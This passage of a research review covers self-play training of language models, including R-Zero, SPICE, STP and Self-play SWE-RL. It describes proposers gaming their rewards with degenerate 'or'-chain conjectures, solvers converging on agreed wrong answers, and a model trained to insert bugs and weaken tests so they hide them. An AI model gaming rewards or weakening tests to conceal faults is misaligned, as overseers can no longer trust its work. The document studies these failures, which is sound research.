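Here J is the number of distinct tokens the new theorem shares with its seed, divided by the number of distinct tokens in the two together. An exact copy has J = 1 and gets no reward. A theorem with a cosine of 0.9 and J = 0.9 gets a reward of only 0.09, while a less aligned but more original one, with a cosine of 0.4 and J = 0.2, gets 0.32.

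With this factor, the share of near-copies stayed below 0.5 per cent from iteration 60 onwards. The measure can miss copies with renamed variables, because renaming reduces the number of shared tokens. At iteration 40, 1.5 per cent of the theorems had J above 0.8, but after the researchers standardised the variable names, 4.5 per cent had J of at least 0.9.

Training with the corrected reward took 93 iterations to match the result that the difficulty reward reached in 150, and used 40 per cent fewer GPU-hours. After 150 iterations, it had proved only 21 more theorems, 2,031 against 2,010 out of 3,323. Progress was slow by then, so a small lead in theorems corresponded to a large difference in training time. Rewarding novelty alone did worse than rewarding difficulty, which suggests that the cosine helped, but the team ran each version only once.

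## R-Zero and self-questioning models, which have no reliable answer key

CompassPlay could check its theorems with Lean, and Absolute Zero could run its programs to find their outputs. No such tool can check the answer to an algebra word problem that a model has just made up. Two systems from August 2025 instead have the model answer each question several times and treat the most common answer as correct. The solver then learns from a self-consistency reward, which depends on whether an answer agrees with the model's other answers, so a wrong answer can earn it.

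### The majority answer as the key

In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) gave a small Qwen model a topic, such as three-digit arithmetic, but no example problems. The same network acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a question, and the solver answers it four times. The solver gets a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the most common one and 0 for each of the others. The proposer gets a reward of 1 unless all four answers agree, which suggests that the question is too easy, or all four differ, which suggests that it is too hard.

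"Self-Questioning Language Models" discusses having the proposer supply an answer with each question, but finds no reason to trust its answer over the solver's. For programming problems, where testing a solution is easier than writing one, the proposer also writes five tests, and the solver's reward is the share that its program passes. These tests can be wrong too, since the same model writes them.

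| Training | Three-digit multiplication | Linear equations | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 44.0 | 32.0 |
| Reward for answer format only | 82.6 | 55.3 | – |
| Self-play without proposer updates | 93.4 | 56.3 | 34.3 |
| Full self-play | 94.8 | 60.0 | 39.1 |

These figures average the best test score from each of three runs, which inflates them somewhat. In multiplication, most of the gain came from the majority vote. In algebra, the format reward alone produced about 70 per cent of the gain.

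One of the paper's examples shows how the vote can go wrong. After 20 steps, the proposer wrote 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The solver worked out the division as about 3.69, dropped the fraction and answered 235, when the correct answer is about 235.69. If most of the attempts dropped the fraction, the reward would make that mistake more likely. Chen and colleagues warned that the system cannot correct an error the model makes consistently, and that it had no safeguard to keep the questions safe, relevant or reasonable.

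### R-Zero's labels get worse each round

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of a base model and train them separately, one as proposer and one as solver. Each round has three stages:

1. The proposer trains for five steps while the solver stays fixed. The solver answers each new question 10 times, and the proposer's reward depends on the share of answers that match the most common one.
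2. The proposer writes 8,000 questions. A filter keeps those where 3 to 7 of the 10 answers match, and the most common answer becomes the label.
3. The solver trains on these questions for 15 steps, earning 1 for each answer that matches the label and 0 for any other.

If a is the share of matching answers, the proposer's reward is

1 − 2|a − ½|

minus a penalty for repetition. To calculate the penalty, the program groups questions with similar wording and subtracts the group's share of the batch. The total cannot fall below zero.

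Over three rounds of R-Zero, the average on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1 for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 49.2 to 54.7 for Qwen3-8B-Base. Two OctoThinker models, which derive from Llama, gained only 2 to 3 points. The 4B model reached 44.4 when trained on questions from an untrained proposer, so training the proposer seems to have mattered more in R-Zero than in Absolute Zero.

Huang and colleagues then checked the labels against answers from GPT-4o and, in a separate analysis, Gemini. They also tried a version in which one network plays both roles:

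| Round | Mathematics score, two networks | Labels correct, by GPT-4o | Labels correct, by Gemini | Mathematics score, one network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71% | 47.3 |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56% | 47.0 |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 49% | 45.6 |
| 4 | 46.5 | – | 42% | 43.9 |

Both judges found that the share of correct labels fell, though they disagree about how high it was. The questions were also getting harder. The solver from the first round answered 59 per cent of that round's questions correctly, but only 47 per cent of the third round's. The majority answer was therefore wrong more often, and the next solver was trained on those wrong answers. With one network, the scores fell from the second round on, and Gemini judged only 33 per cent of the third round's labels correct.

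Wrong labels may not fully explain the decline. A 0.6B model began to decline when 71 per cent of its labels were still correct, while the 4B model kept improving until the figure was 49 per cent. Huang and colleagues suspected that training only on a model's own output also reduces variety and strengthens its biases. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes early gains followed by a plateau or decline as common in self-play for reasoning, and *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) partly attributes this pattern to feedback loops that reinforce a model's existing mistakes.

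### What different rewards pay for a hard question

The systems also disagree about how hard a good question should be. Here p is the solve rate, and for comparison the table treats R-Zero's agreement share as if it were one:

| Proposer's reward | p = 1/8 | p = 1/2 | p = 7/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − p, as in Absolute Zero | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| R-Zero, before the repetition penalty | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
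| Variance, p(1 − p) | 0.109 | 0.25 | 0.109 |
| Variance multiplied by 4 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Self-questioning, all or nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Absolute Zero's reward is seven times as high at a solve rate of 1/8 as at 7/8. R-Zero's reward is the same at both rates, and so is the variance. Both peak at a solve rate of 1/2, but the variance falls more slowly on either side.

Huang and colleagues justify the peak with a result from earlier work. The distance between the solver's policy and the best policy is at least p(1 − p) / 2β², where β controls how much randomness training encourages. This lower bound is largest at p = ½, which suggests, but does not prove, that such questions leave the solver the most to learn.

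*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared all four rewards in a system that takes questions and answers from documents. The variance version, which rescales p(1 − p) with a bell-shaped curve, did best, averaging 50.6 in mathematics and 35.0 in general reasoning. R-Zero's reward scored 50.0 and 33.9, the all-or-nothing reward 48.6 and 31.6, and Absolute Zero's 48.2 and 30.8. But when Chae and colleagues moved the peak of Absolute Zero's reward to one half, accuracy fell slightly, so the best reward shape may depend on the tasks.

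R-Zero has a further problem because it measures agreement among the solver's answers instead of the solve rate. If half the answers to a question agree, the solver may be getting it right half the time, or half the attempts may share a mistake. If the question has two equally natural readings, agreement can stay near one half however good the solver becomes, and the proposer keeps earning the highest reward. In the same way, a designer rewarded for regret kept earning reward from Beukman and colleagues' T-junctions.

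### Seven runs with and without a data gate

Many researchers have tried to prevent collapse by improving the reward. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, argue that it matters more which tasks enter training at all. To test this, they returned to a setting with a reliable checker, so that they could remove it from one part of the system at a time. In a loop modelled on Absolute Zero, Qwen3-4B-Base wrote Python programs with inputs and predicted what they would print. The interpreter could play a part in three places:

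- **The data gate.** As in Absolute Zero, a program must run and give the same output twice. With the gate off, every response in a readable format enters.
- **The solver's reward.** The grounded version is 1 if the answer matches the interpreter's output and 0 otherwise. The self-consistency version is the share of the group's 16 answers that agree with it, counting itself.
- **The proposer's reward.** This is 1 minus the solve rate over eight attempts. The grounded version compares the attempts with the interpreter's output, and the ungrounded version with the output that the proposer claimed.

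The team ran seven of the eight possible combinations. They repeated them in a much simpler language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. For example, MAX(ADD(x, 3), MUL(y, 2)) gives 10 when x is 4 and y is 5. The table shows the share of test answers that were correct:

| Gate | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Simple language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
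| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Grounded | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Ungrounded | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Self-consistency | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Self-consistency | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, training worked in every run with the gate and collapsed in every run without it, whichever reward was used. With the gate on, replacing the solver's grounded reward with self-consistency lowered the score by only 4 points.

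### How 16 answers come to agree on a mistake

Take the one-line program `print(round(2.5))`. Python rounds halves to the nearest even number, so it prints 2, but suppose that 12 of the solver's 16 answers are 3:

| Answer | Attempts | Self-consistency reward | Compared with average | Grounded reward | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (wrong) | 12 | 0.75 | +0.125 | 0 | −0.25 |
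| 2 (right) | 4 | 0.25 | −0.375 | 1 | +0.75 |

The self-consistency reward makes the wrong answer more probable, whereas the grounded reward favors the right one. Once all 16 answers are 3, each earns the maximum self-consistency reward of 1, although the solver's accuracy is zero. No answer scores above average, so this question no longer changes the policy. In the two ungated Python runs with self-consistency, the difference between reward and accuracy reached nearly 1 within about 200 steps.

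This program would pass the gate because it always prints 2. The gate does not correct the vote, so the gated runs probably stayed stable because the majority was right often enough on programs with a definite output. Without the gate, the pool also contains programs that crash or behave unpredictably. These have no right answer, but the solver can still earn the full reward by giving the same answer every time.

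A grounded solver failed for a different reason. Without the gate, the proposer wrote Python programs whose output depended on things like random ordering or side effects. The interpreter's answer to such a program depends partly on chance, so the solver learns nothing from matching it. In the simpler language, which cannot produce ambiguous outputs, grounded solvers stayed near their starting level without the gate, while self-consistency solvers still got worse. But the evidence from this language is weaker than the Python results, because the gated gains were only 7 to 10 points on a test of 150 questions.

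Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tried was enough without the gate. Every version used a proposer reward that, as they state it, is highest when every attempt fails. Absolute Zero gives the proposer no reward for such tasks, and the experiment does not show whether that rule would have delayed the collapse.

### Why a better-informed proposer sped up the collapse

Two ungated Python runs used a self-consistency solver, and the one with the grounded proposer collapsed sooner. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They explain that a proposer scored against the interpreter tends to write clean, well-structured programs. The solver's 16 attempts agree more easily on these programs, so it reaches a false consensus in fewer steps.

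Clean programs cannot be the sole cause, because with the gate on, training with the same two rewards used only clean programs and reached 0.67. In the simpler language, the run with the grounded proposer also ended higher, at 0.38 against 0.18 for the other run.

### A gate that leaks

The team next let a fixed percentage of the rejected programs through, using self-consistency for the solver and an ungrounded proposer. At a leak rate of 5 per cent, the gap between reward and accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20 per cent, but it was 0.004 at 40 per cent.

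The average score on a broader test, which included other kinds of task, did not show this collapse. At a leak rate of 40 per cent, it was 0.329, slightly above the starting score of 0.313.

Loosening the gate later did not help either. After 150 steps with a strict gate, the researchers raised the leak rate to 5 per cent. By step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the run that stayed strict. Oddly, the same leak had done almost no harm when it was present from the beginning, which suggests that single runs vary a good deal.

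Under the strict gate, fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's tasks entered the pool late in training, and the solver stopped improving once it had exhausted the stored ones. Such a gate also ensures only that tasks have definite answers, and even with a perfect checker, a proposer of theorems can fill training with degenerate conjectures.

### R-Quest and questions that make no sense

R-Zero writes its mathematics questions in ordinary language, so it cannot run them to check whether they have an answer. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6-Sol judge whether 200 questions from each round were valid. The share judged valid fell from 76.5 per cent in the first round to 39.5 per cent in the fifth. In a larger collection of invalid questions, the most common faults were contradictory conditions, lack of a solution and ambiguity.

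R-Zero's filter made this worse. Huang and colleagues had expected it to remove badly posed questions because the solver's answers to them would rarely match. But in the fifth round only 27.6 per cent of the questions that passed the filter were valid, and an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one. This is probably because the solver often gives the same answer each time to a clear question it can solve, and the filter discards questions with more than 7 or 8 matching answers out of 10. Answers to a flawed question more easily split between a few interpretations, which puts the question in the middle range of agreement that the filter keeps as usefully difficult.

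To test whether invalid questions do harm, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both versions contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in one version and repaired by GPT-5.6-Sol in the other. The model's average mathematics score rose from 46.2 to 49.9 after training on the repaired version, but only to 46.5 after training on the version with invalid questions.

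The questions also became repetitive. In the fifth round, three types of question made up 59.5 per cent of the sample. R-Zero's repetition penalty missed much of this because it compares wording, and it split the largest type into 22 groups. For example, each question in a type that fills 30 per cent of a batch should receive a penalty of 0.30, but it receives only about 0.014 if the type is split evenly into 22 groups.

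Li and colleagues' remedy, R-Quest, uses the solver itself to filter out invalid questions. Before self-play, the solver trains on 1,943 R-Zero questions labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol and learns either to answer a question or to call it invalid. During self-play, it judges each new question nine times. If most verdicts are "invalid", the question stays out of training and the proposer receives a negative reward.

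A frozen copy of the base model also compares each question with eight others from the batch. If any is essentially the same exercise, the proposer gets no reward for difficulty. A question whose type makes up 10 per cent of the batch has a 43 per cent chance (0.9⁸) of passing. If the type makes up 30 per cent, the chance falls to 6 per cent.

| After ten rounds | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
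| Average mathematics score (46.2 before training) | 34.6 | 51.9 |
| Majority answers correct, on valid questions | 2.1% | 54.7% |

By the tenth round, R-Zero's majority answer was almost never right, even on valid questions. From the fourth round on, at least 94.5 per cent of R-Quest's questions were valid. Its performance collapsed in the later rounds without the validity check but declined only mildly without the novelty check. Comparing each question with 16 others instead of eight reduced repetition further but lowered the mathematics scores, perhaps because it also removed harder versions of familiar exercises.

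The improvement depends on a much stronger model, which labelled the first training set. That model also judged the final questions, so some of the rise in validity may reflect the solver learning its particular standards. After ten rounds, the solver caught 86 per cent of the invalid questions in a separate set but, based on the paper's balanced accuracy figures, also rejected about 40 per cent of the valid ones. Nearly half of R-Quest's majority answers were still wrong, although its scores held up.

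### Taking the answer from a document

Another remedy is to give the proposer a source of answers that the solver lacks. In SPICE, one model plays both roles. As proposer, it reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and writes a question whose answer is in the text. As solver, it sees only the question and is rewarded for matching the document's answer instead of the majority answer.

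From one passage about the solar system, the proposer generated an early question about the diameter of the Moon. Later in training, it used the same passage to generate a question about the distance between an imaginary planet with perfect eclipses and its star. The solver had to work out the distance from the sizes of the moon and star, while the proposer could take the answer, 149,600,000 km, from the passage. The numbers in the question give about 149.7 million km, but the question was multiple choice, so the nearest option was clear.

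SPICE raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on 11 mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks from 35.8 to 44.9. In the same comparison, R-Zero raised it to 39.5 and Absolute Zero to 40.7. Questions from a fixed 32-billion-parameter model raised it to 43.0, so the stronger model's questions helped less than SPICE did. When Liu and colleagues tested SPICE with and without documents, it scored 43.9 with them and 40.7 without.

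SPICE needs a prepared collection of documents. *WIST* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the open web instead. A user names a subject, and the model divides it into narrower topics, for example from mathematics to calculus to differential equations to one method of solving them. The program searches the web for the narrowest topic, cleans the pages it finds and uses them as SPICE uses its documents. It then favours branches of the subject that have recently produced questions of medium difficulty, meaning those with 3 to 5 correct answers out of 8.

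The WIST team reported these averages over the same 11 benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | OctoThinker-3B | OctoThinker-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 22.9 |
| R-Zero | 40.6 | 45.5 | 22.5 | 30.6 |
| SPICE | 41.8 | 46.0 | 25.2 | 31.4 |
| WIST | 43.1 | 46.7 | 24.5 | 32.6 |

In WIST's comparison, SPICE leads R-Zero by only 1.2 points on Qwen3-4B, compared with 5.4 in the SPICE paper. SPICE had no public code, so WIST reimplemented it and trained it for 50 iterations instead of the original 640. The comparison may therefore understate SPICE's performance, and the size of the benefit from documents remains uncertain.

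Documents helped more where the model lacked knowledge. When the training subject was medicine, Qwen3-8B's average on three medical tests rose from 40.2 to 55.0 with WIST and to 53.1 with SPICE, which used medical papers. R-Zero, a closed loop, reached only 45.1. A closed loop can make a model better at using what it knows, but it can't supply medical facts the model never learned.

The answer key is still imperfect, because the proposer can misread a passage and the passage itself can be wrong. Web pages are noisier than a curated collection, and WIST suggests that this is one reason its method fell behind SPICE on the smallest model. Reducing the cleaning to basic removal of page layout lowered scores by 0.5 to 1.7 points.

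## Theorem provers and coding agents that set their own problems

R-Zero's solver got worse partly because it trained on wrong answers. A proof checker such as Lean prevents wrong answers from being accepted, so when self-play fails in theorem proving, it fails for other reasons. Usually, the proposer drifts towards theorems that are true and hard but don't help the solver prove anything else.

In Lean, a theorem and its proof are both code. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from axioms, definitions and already proved theorems. It does not check whether the theorem was worth proving. For example, Lean would accept a proof of "either 2 + 2 = 4, or every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", because the first half alone makes the statement true.

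### Minimo and STP

Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, built an agent called Minimo that starts with only the axioms of a subject and a randomly initialized language model. The model writes conjectures and searches for their proofs. At each step, it can choose only symbols that keep the conjecture well formed, so even the untrained model produces meaningful statements. The model is trained to write conjectures that are hard but it can still prove. When a search fails, Minimo learns from any other statements the search proved along the way.

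Minimo improved at proving its own conjectures in logic, arithmetic and group theory, as well as some theorems written by people. But Poesia and colleagues acknowledged that its harder conjectures were mostly just longer.

STP, short for Self-play Theorem Prover, starts from a pretrained model that can already write Lean proofs. Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, gave it LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 statements translated from ordinary mathematics problems, without proofs. Each round has four steps:

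1. The conjecturer receives a theorem that the model has already proved, together with the proof and one lemma (a helper theorem) from it. It writes a related conjecture.
2. The prover makes 32 attempts at each new conjecture and at each LeanWorkbook statement that it has not yet proved.
3. Lean checks the attempts, and the prover trains on correct proofs of statements with a solve rate below one half.
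4. The conjecturer trains on those of its conjectures that the prover solved at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts.

The conjectures made rewards much less sparse. At one stage of a parallel experiment with another proof checker, Isabelle, the model wrote 2.5 million proofs for the statements it had not yet proved, and only 131 were correct. By contrast, it proved at least 47 per cent of the generated conjectures.

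After 48 rounds in Lean and 241 million attempted proofs, STP had proved 28.5 per cent of LeanWorkbook, more than twice the previous best of about 13 per cent. The highest achievable share is well below 100 per cent, because many statements lost an assumption or were wrong to begin with. Dong and Ma examined 20 unproved statements by hand and judged 13 unprovable, which puts the highest achievable share between 38.7 and 68.5 per cent.

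The final model also did well on miniF2F, a separate test of high-school mathematics. It solved 65.0 per cent of the problems in at least one of 3,200 attempts (pass@3200), compared with 54.9 per cent for a version of the same base model that DeepSeek had trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

Dong and Ma added three safeguards because they did not expect the solve rate alone to keep the conjectures useful. First, a conjecture counts only if its proof uses the lemma given to the conjecturer. Second, a filter removes the fifth of the remaining conjectures with the lowest ratio of proof length to statement length, because a long statement with a short proof is often needlessly complicated. Third, the training gives more weight to conjectures that resemble the unproved LeanWorkbook statements, which makes the conjecturer less likely to settle on one topic.

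Some odd conjectures still got through. One seed theorem was that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1 for any whole number n ≥ 2. From this, the conjecturer produced the claim that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1. This is true, but the seed already implies that the remainder is 0. Dong and Ma thought the exercise might still help the model connect algebra with number theory. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's conjectures tend to concentrate on particular topics even when the seeds are varied.

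### Self-Guided Self-Play

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), including Dong and Ma, argue that this drift is why self-play for language models stops helping in long runs. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, uses three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write Lean proofs. The Solver proves theorems, the Conjecturer writes practice theorems, and the Guide scores them. The Solver and the Conjecturer train separately, while the Guide stays fixed.

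The team aimed to prove as many as possible of 3,323 target theorems, a set from which they had removed theorems that were easy or seemed impossible to prove. In each round, the Conjecturer writes a simpler theorem for each target the Solver has not yet proved, which should help the Solver prove that target. The Solver then attempts every target and every simpler theorem eight times, and trains on correct proofs of the theorems with a solve rate of at most one half.

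The Conjecturer's reward is a product:

R = R_solve × R_guide

The first factor is 1 − s, where s is the solve rate of the practice theorem. It is zero if all eight attempts fail, or if the theorem is among the easiest 30 per cent of the round. The second factor is the Guide's score:

R_guide = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance to the target runs from 0 to 5, and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem has assumptions it doesn't need, and 0 otherwise. If complexity is 3 or 4, the whole score is zero. A few invented cases show how the two factors work together:

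| Practice theorem | Solve rate | R_solve | R_guide | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly useful, with one simple conclusion | 3/8 | 0.625 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 4.4 |
| Unrelated to the target, but tidy | 3/8 | 0.625 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 2.5 |
| Related, but with many unrelated "or" clauses | 1/8 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of the target | 0 | 0 | 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 |

The rubric is fairly lenient about relevance, since the tidy but unrelated theorem still earns more than half as much as the useful one. Copies earn nothing because the Solver can't yet prove the target. Copying did earn a reward in CompassPlay, where the seed was a theorem the solver had already proved.

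### Results over 200 rounds

The main run went through the targets more than 230 times and generated over 6 billion tokens. STP generated 51.3 billion tokens but ran for only 48 rounds, so the new experiment was a better test of what happens after many rounds of self-play.

Bailey and colleagues counted a target as solved if the Solver had proved it at least once during training. To estimate where each method would level off, they fitted the curve

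R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the number of responses generated so far, and R₀ is the solve rate at the start. A is the asymptotic solve rate, which the curve approaches with unlimited computing power. C_mid and B determine when the curve rises and how steeply.

Self-Guided Self-Play reached an asymptotic solve rate of 67.1 per cent, 7 per cent higher than the best method that used reinforcement learning alone. Reinforcement learning left 1,346 of the targets unproved after 4 million generations. Self-Guided Self-Play proved almost 10 per cent of these, but it had 8 million generations. It also overtook STP after about 1 million generations on the same targets.

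The 7B model proved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, but the larger model had only four attempts at each target (pass@4) and no training on them. Over 200 rounds, the smaller model had about 1,600 attempts at each and trained on every success that was not too easy. Its improvement on these theorems does not show that it is a better prover in general. Extra attempts cannot be the whole explanation, because drawing many more proofs from the untrained model worked less well.

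### "Or" conclusions and other ways to drift

When the researchers removed the Guide, the Conjecturer began to write theorems whose conclusions were long chains of alternatives joined by "or". Their share rose to over 80 per cent, compared with less than 10 per cent among the targets, and conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Such a conclusion is true if any one of its alternatives is, so the Solver probably had to search through many irrelevant alternatives for the one it could prove. That can produce a low but positive solve rate, which R_solve rewards, without teaching the Solver any new mathematics.

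The version without the Guide produced many more solvable practice theorems than the full method but proved fewer targets, with an asymptotic solve rate of 65.5 per cent. When the unsolved targets were also removed from the Conjecturer's input, it wrote theorems on any subject. Many were still suitably difficult, but the Solver did no better than with reinforcement learning alone.

One way to prevent drift is not to train the Conjecturer. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for olympiad problems, uses a fixed Gemini model to write practice problems. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, a frozen Conjecturer worked better than reinforcement learning alone but worse than a trained one, even one trained without the Guide. The Solver soon learned to prove the kinds of theorem that the frozen Conjecturer could write, so fewer of its problems were useful practice.

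The Solver can also cause the breakdown. When it was trained with CISPO, a popular method similar to GRPO, its answers quickly lost their variety. If a Solver writes nearly the same proof eight times, the attempts tend to all succeed or all fail, and the Conjecturer gets no reward either way. The Conjecturer therefore stopped learning, and the asymptotic solve rate was essentially the same as for CISPO without practice theorems. Training only on correct proofs of harder theorems kept the Solver's answers varied enough to avoid this.

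### How much of the guidance came from people

The Guide contributed less than the name "self-guidance" suggests. Most of the improvement over reinforcement learning remained without it, as long as the Conjecturer could see the unsolved targets. The Guide raised the asymptotic solve rate by 1.6 percentage points, and Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. The version with the Guide was also ahead throughout training, which is better evidence that the Guide helps.

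The researchers also shaped what the Guide looks for. They ran a long trial, read the theorems it generated and changed the Guide's instructions to penalise the faults they found. The final rubric gives a low score to conclusions with several unrelated "or" clauses. Such conclusions stayed rare in the main run, which shows that the Conjecturer responded to the penalty, but not that the model would have recognised the problem by itself.

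This still took far less human work than writing thousands of practice theorems, and the rubric kept working for 200 rounds. But a longer run or another subject may produce a new kind of fault. Bailey and colleagues expect that a fixed Guide will not be enough for the hardest problems. They suggest training it on the Solver's progress, for example by giving high scores to practice theorems that were soon followed by a proof of their target.

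Two other systems judge a theorem by whether it helps to prove others, so no one has to define elegance. *Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics* adds to Minimo's loop a test of whether later proofs reuse a theorem and whether the theorem makes those proofs more likely to succeed. The agent in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* also starts from axioms, and it saves useful theorems in a library so that later searches can use them as lemmas. It discovered tens of thousands of theorems and found proofs for some human-written benchmark problems. The library also improved a separate language model's proofs.

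### Conditions for exponential growth

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, work out conditions under which a prover and a conjecturer could keep expanding what they can prove. They treat theorems as points in an infinite network, where two theorems can be neighbours if every prover of the kind studied has about the same success rate on both. The conjecturer moves at random from known theorems to their neighbours, and the prover trains on the theorems the conjecturer finds.

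They proved that the number of theorems within the prover's ability then grows exponentially with the number of rounds, if three main conditions hold:

- The conjecturer can find a theorem's neighbours efficiently.
- A prover trained on a sample of theorems also succeeds on nearly all others from the same distribution.
- The network is well connected. Take any finite set of theorems A, and let |∂A| be the number of links that lead out of it and deg(A) the total number of links its members have. There must be a constant κ such that κ|∂A| ≥ deg(A) for every such set.

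The third condition means that the number of links leading out of a set of theorems has to grow with the size of the set. If the theorems form a line, each linked only to the ones before and after it, a stretch of 1,000 theorems has two links leading out, the same as a stretch of ten, so no constant works and growth is slow. If the network branches like a tree, with three links at every theorem, a connected set of 1,000 has 1,002 links leading out, and the condition holds with κ = 3.

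The theory assumes that real mathematics looks more like the tree. Even if it does, exponential growth in the number of theorems proved may be worth little, because the count includes every trivial variation. A prover that learned to add ever longer numbers could satisfy the theorem without discovering anything. Chen and Li recognise this and propose a second measure, which counts all theorems within a few steps of those the prover can already prove. Variations of one theorem score low because they share many neighbours, so the measure favours theorems from different areas. Chen and Li's improved conjecturer chooses neighbours that increase the variety of the training theorems.

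### GASP and hard problems as goalposts

Programming tasks can drift in the same way. Formal verification can make their answers more reliable, and *Propose, Solve, Verify* reports gains on three benchmarks from self-play that checks programs this way. But a more reliable verifier does not ensure that the programs are worth writing. Several groups have instead tied the proposer to real problems, as Bailey and colleagues tied their Conjecturer to unsolved theorems.

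*GASP*, short for Guided Asymmetric Self-Play, adds this kind of steering to Absolute Zero. The researchers started with 601 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest questions. They kept as goalposts 146 that the 7B coder model never solved in 100 attempts, either before or after various kinds of training.

The proposer sees a goalpost and writes an easier version, called a lemma. If the solver gets the lemma right in 30 to 70 per cent of attempts, the proposer writes a harder version of it, called a lift, without seeing the goalpost again. The lift has to have a solve rate between 10 and 50 per cent. The rewards, where p is the solve rate, are

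r_lemma = [4p(1 − p)]⁵

r_lift = 10p((1 − p)/0.9)⁹

The first peaks at a solve rate of one half and the second at one tenth. The proposer gets −0.5 outside the permitted ranges. The program also rejects any task too similar to an earlier one.

The team tested the method on 216 newer LiveCodeBench problems:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 29.7% |
| Absolute Zero | 17.5% | 31.2% |
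| GASP | 18.3% | 33.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on the 601 real problems | 18.9% | 33.1% |
| GASP and the real problems together | 19.9% | 34.5% |

GASP solves about five more problems than Absolute Zero at pass@20. The comparison slightly favours GASP, because the team chose the best checkpoint of each run by its score on these same test problems, while the Absolute Zero model was a single published checkpoint chosen on a broader set of benchmarks. But GASP had trained for only about 50 rounds and was still improving.

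GASP also solved 11 of the 146 goalposts, while Absolute Zero and reinforcement learning on the goalposts alone solved none. That total combines three runs and many checkpoints, with 100 attempts each time, and the model often failed at later checkpoints on goalposts it had solved earlier. Still, the intermediate steps seem to have helped, since the model solved only two goalposts when the proposer wrote hard variants without first writing a lemma.

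However, the goalposts guided the generated problems only loosely. One goalpost is to find how far a man in iron armour can travel across a grid where he cannot move again once he is next to a magnet. The lemma is to find the largest connected open area in a maze, which is a sensible first step. The lift adds diagonal connections and more complicated walls, which make the task harder but bring it no closer to the rule about magnets. *GASP* reports that models often borrow the surface details of a problem, or make it harder just by adding constraints, and the reward does not penalise this.

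### Bugs in real software

*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) uses real bugs to anchor the tasks. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) goes further and runs the whole self-play game in real software projects. Wei, Sun and colleagues argue that a model with only a Python interpreter can learn every detail of Python but not the much larger body of knowledge in real programs.

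Their system, Self-play SWE-RL, gives a 32-billion-parameter model a working copy of a project, without telling it how to run the tests or whether there are any. The same model plays both roles:

1. As the proposer, it explores the project, works out how to run the tests and breaks part of the code. It also removes or weakens some tests so that they no longer reveal the bug.
2. A program checks that the bug makes previously successful tests fail, that weakening the tests hides some of these failures, and that every changed file contributes to the bug.
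3. As the solver, the model sees the broken project and the test changes in reverse, which show what the repaired code has to do. It succeeds if all the original tests pass.
4. If a repair fails, the program can turn the resulting code into a new bug, which resembles the mistakes that programmers make while trying to fix something.

The program restores the original test files before judging a repair, so the solver gains nothing by editing them. It also deletes the project's version history, where the solver might find the correct code.

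After training, the model's solve rate rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It stayed ahead of a model trained on the same projects with human-written issue descriptions and tests. The benchmark issues were written in ordinary language, which self-play had never used, so the improvement was not limited to the format the model had practiced. The training still relied on human data, because people had written all the software that the model was breaking.

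Using those projects was not enough to make the bugs useful. When the prompt only asked for a bug, the proposer tended to make one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver learned least from these. The researchers got better results by telling the proposer to remove substantial pieces of code, and the best results by also having it undo past changes from the project's history. So human choices about what makes a worthwhile bug mattered here too. Wei and colleagues also warn that people could misuse a model trained to insert bugs and weaken tests.

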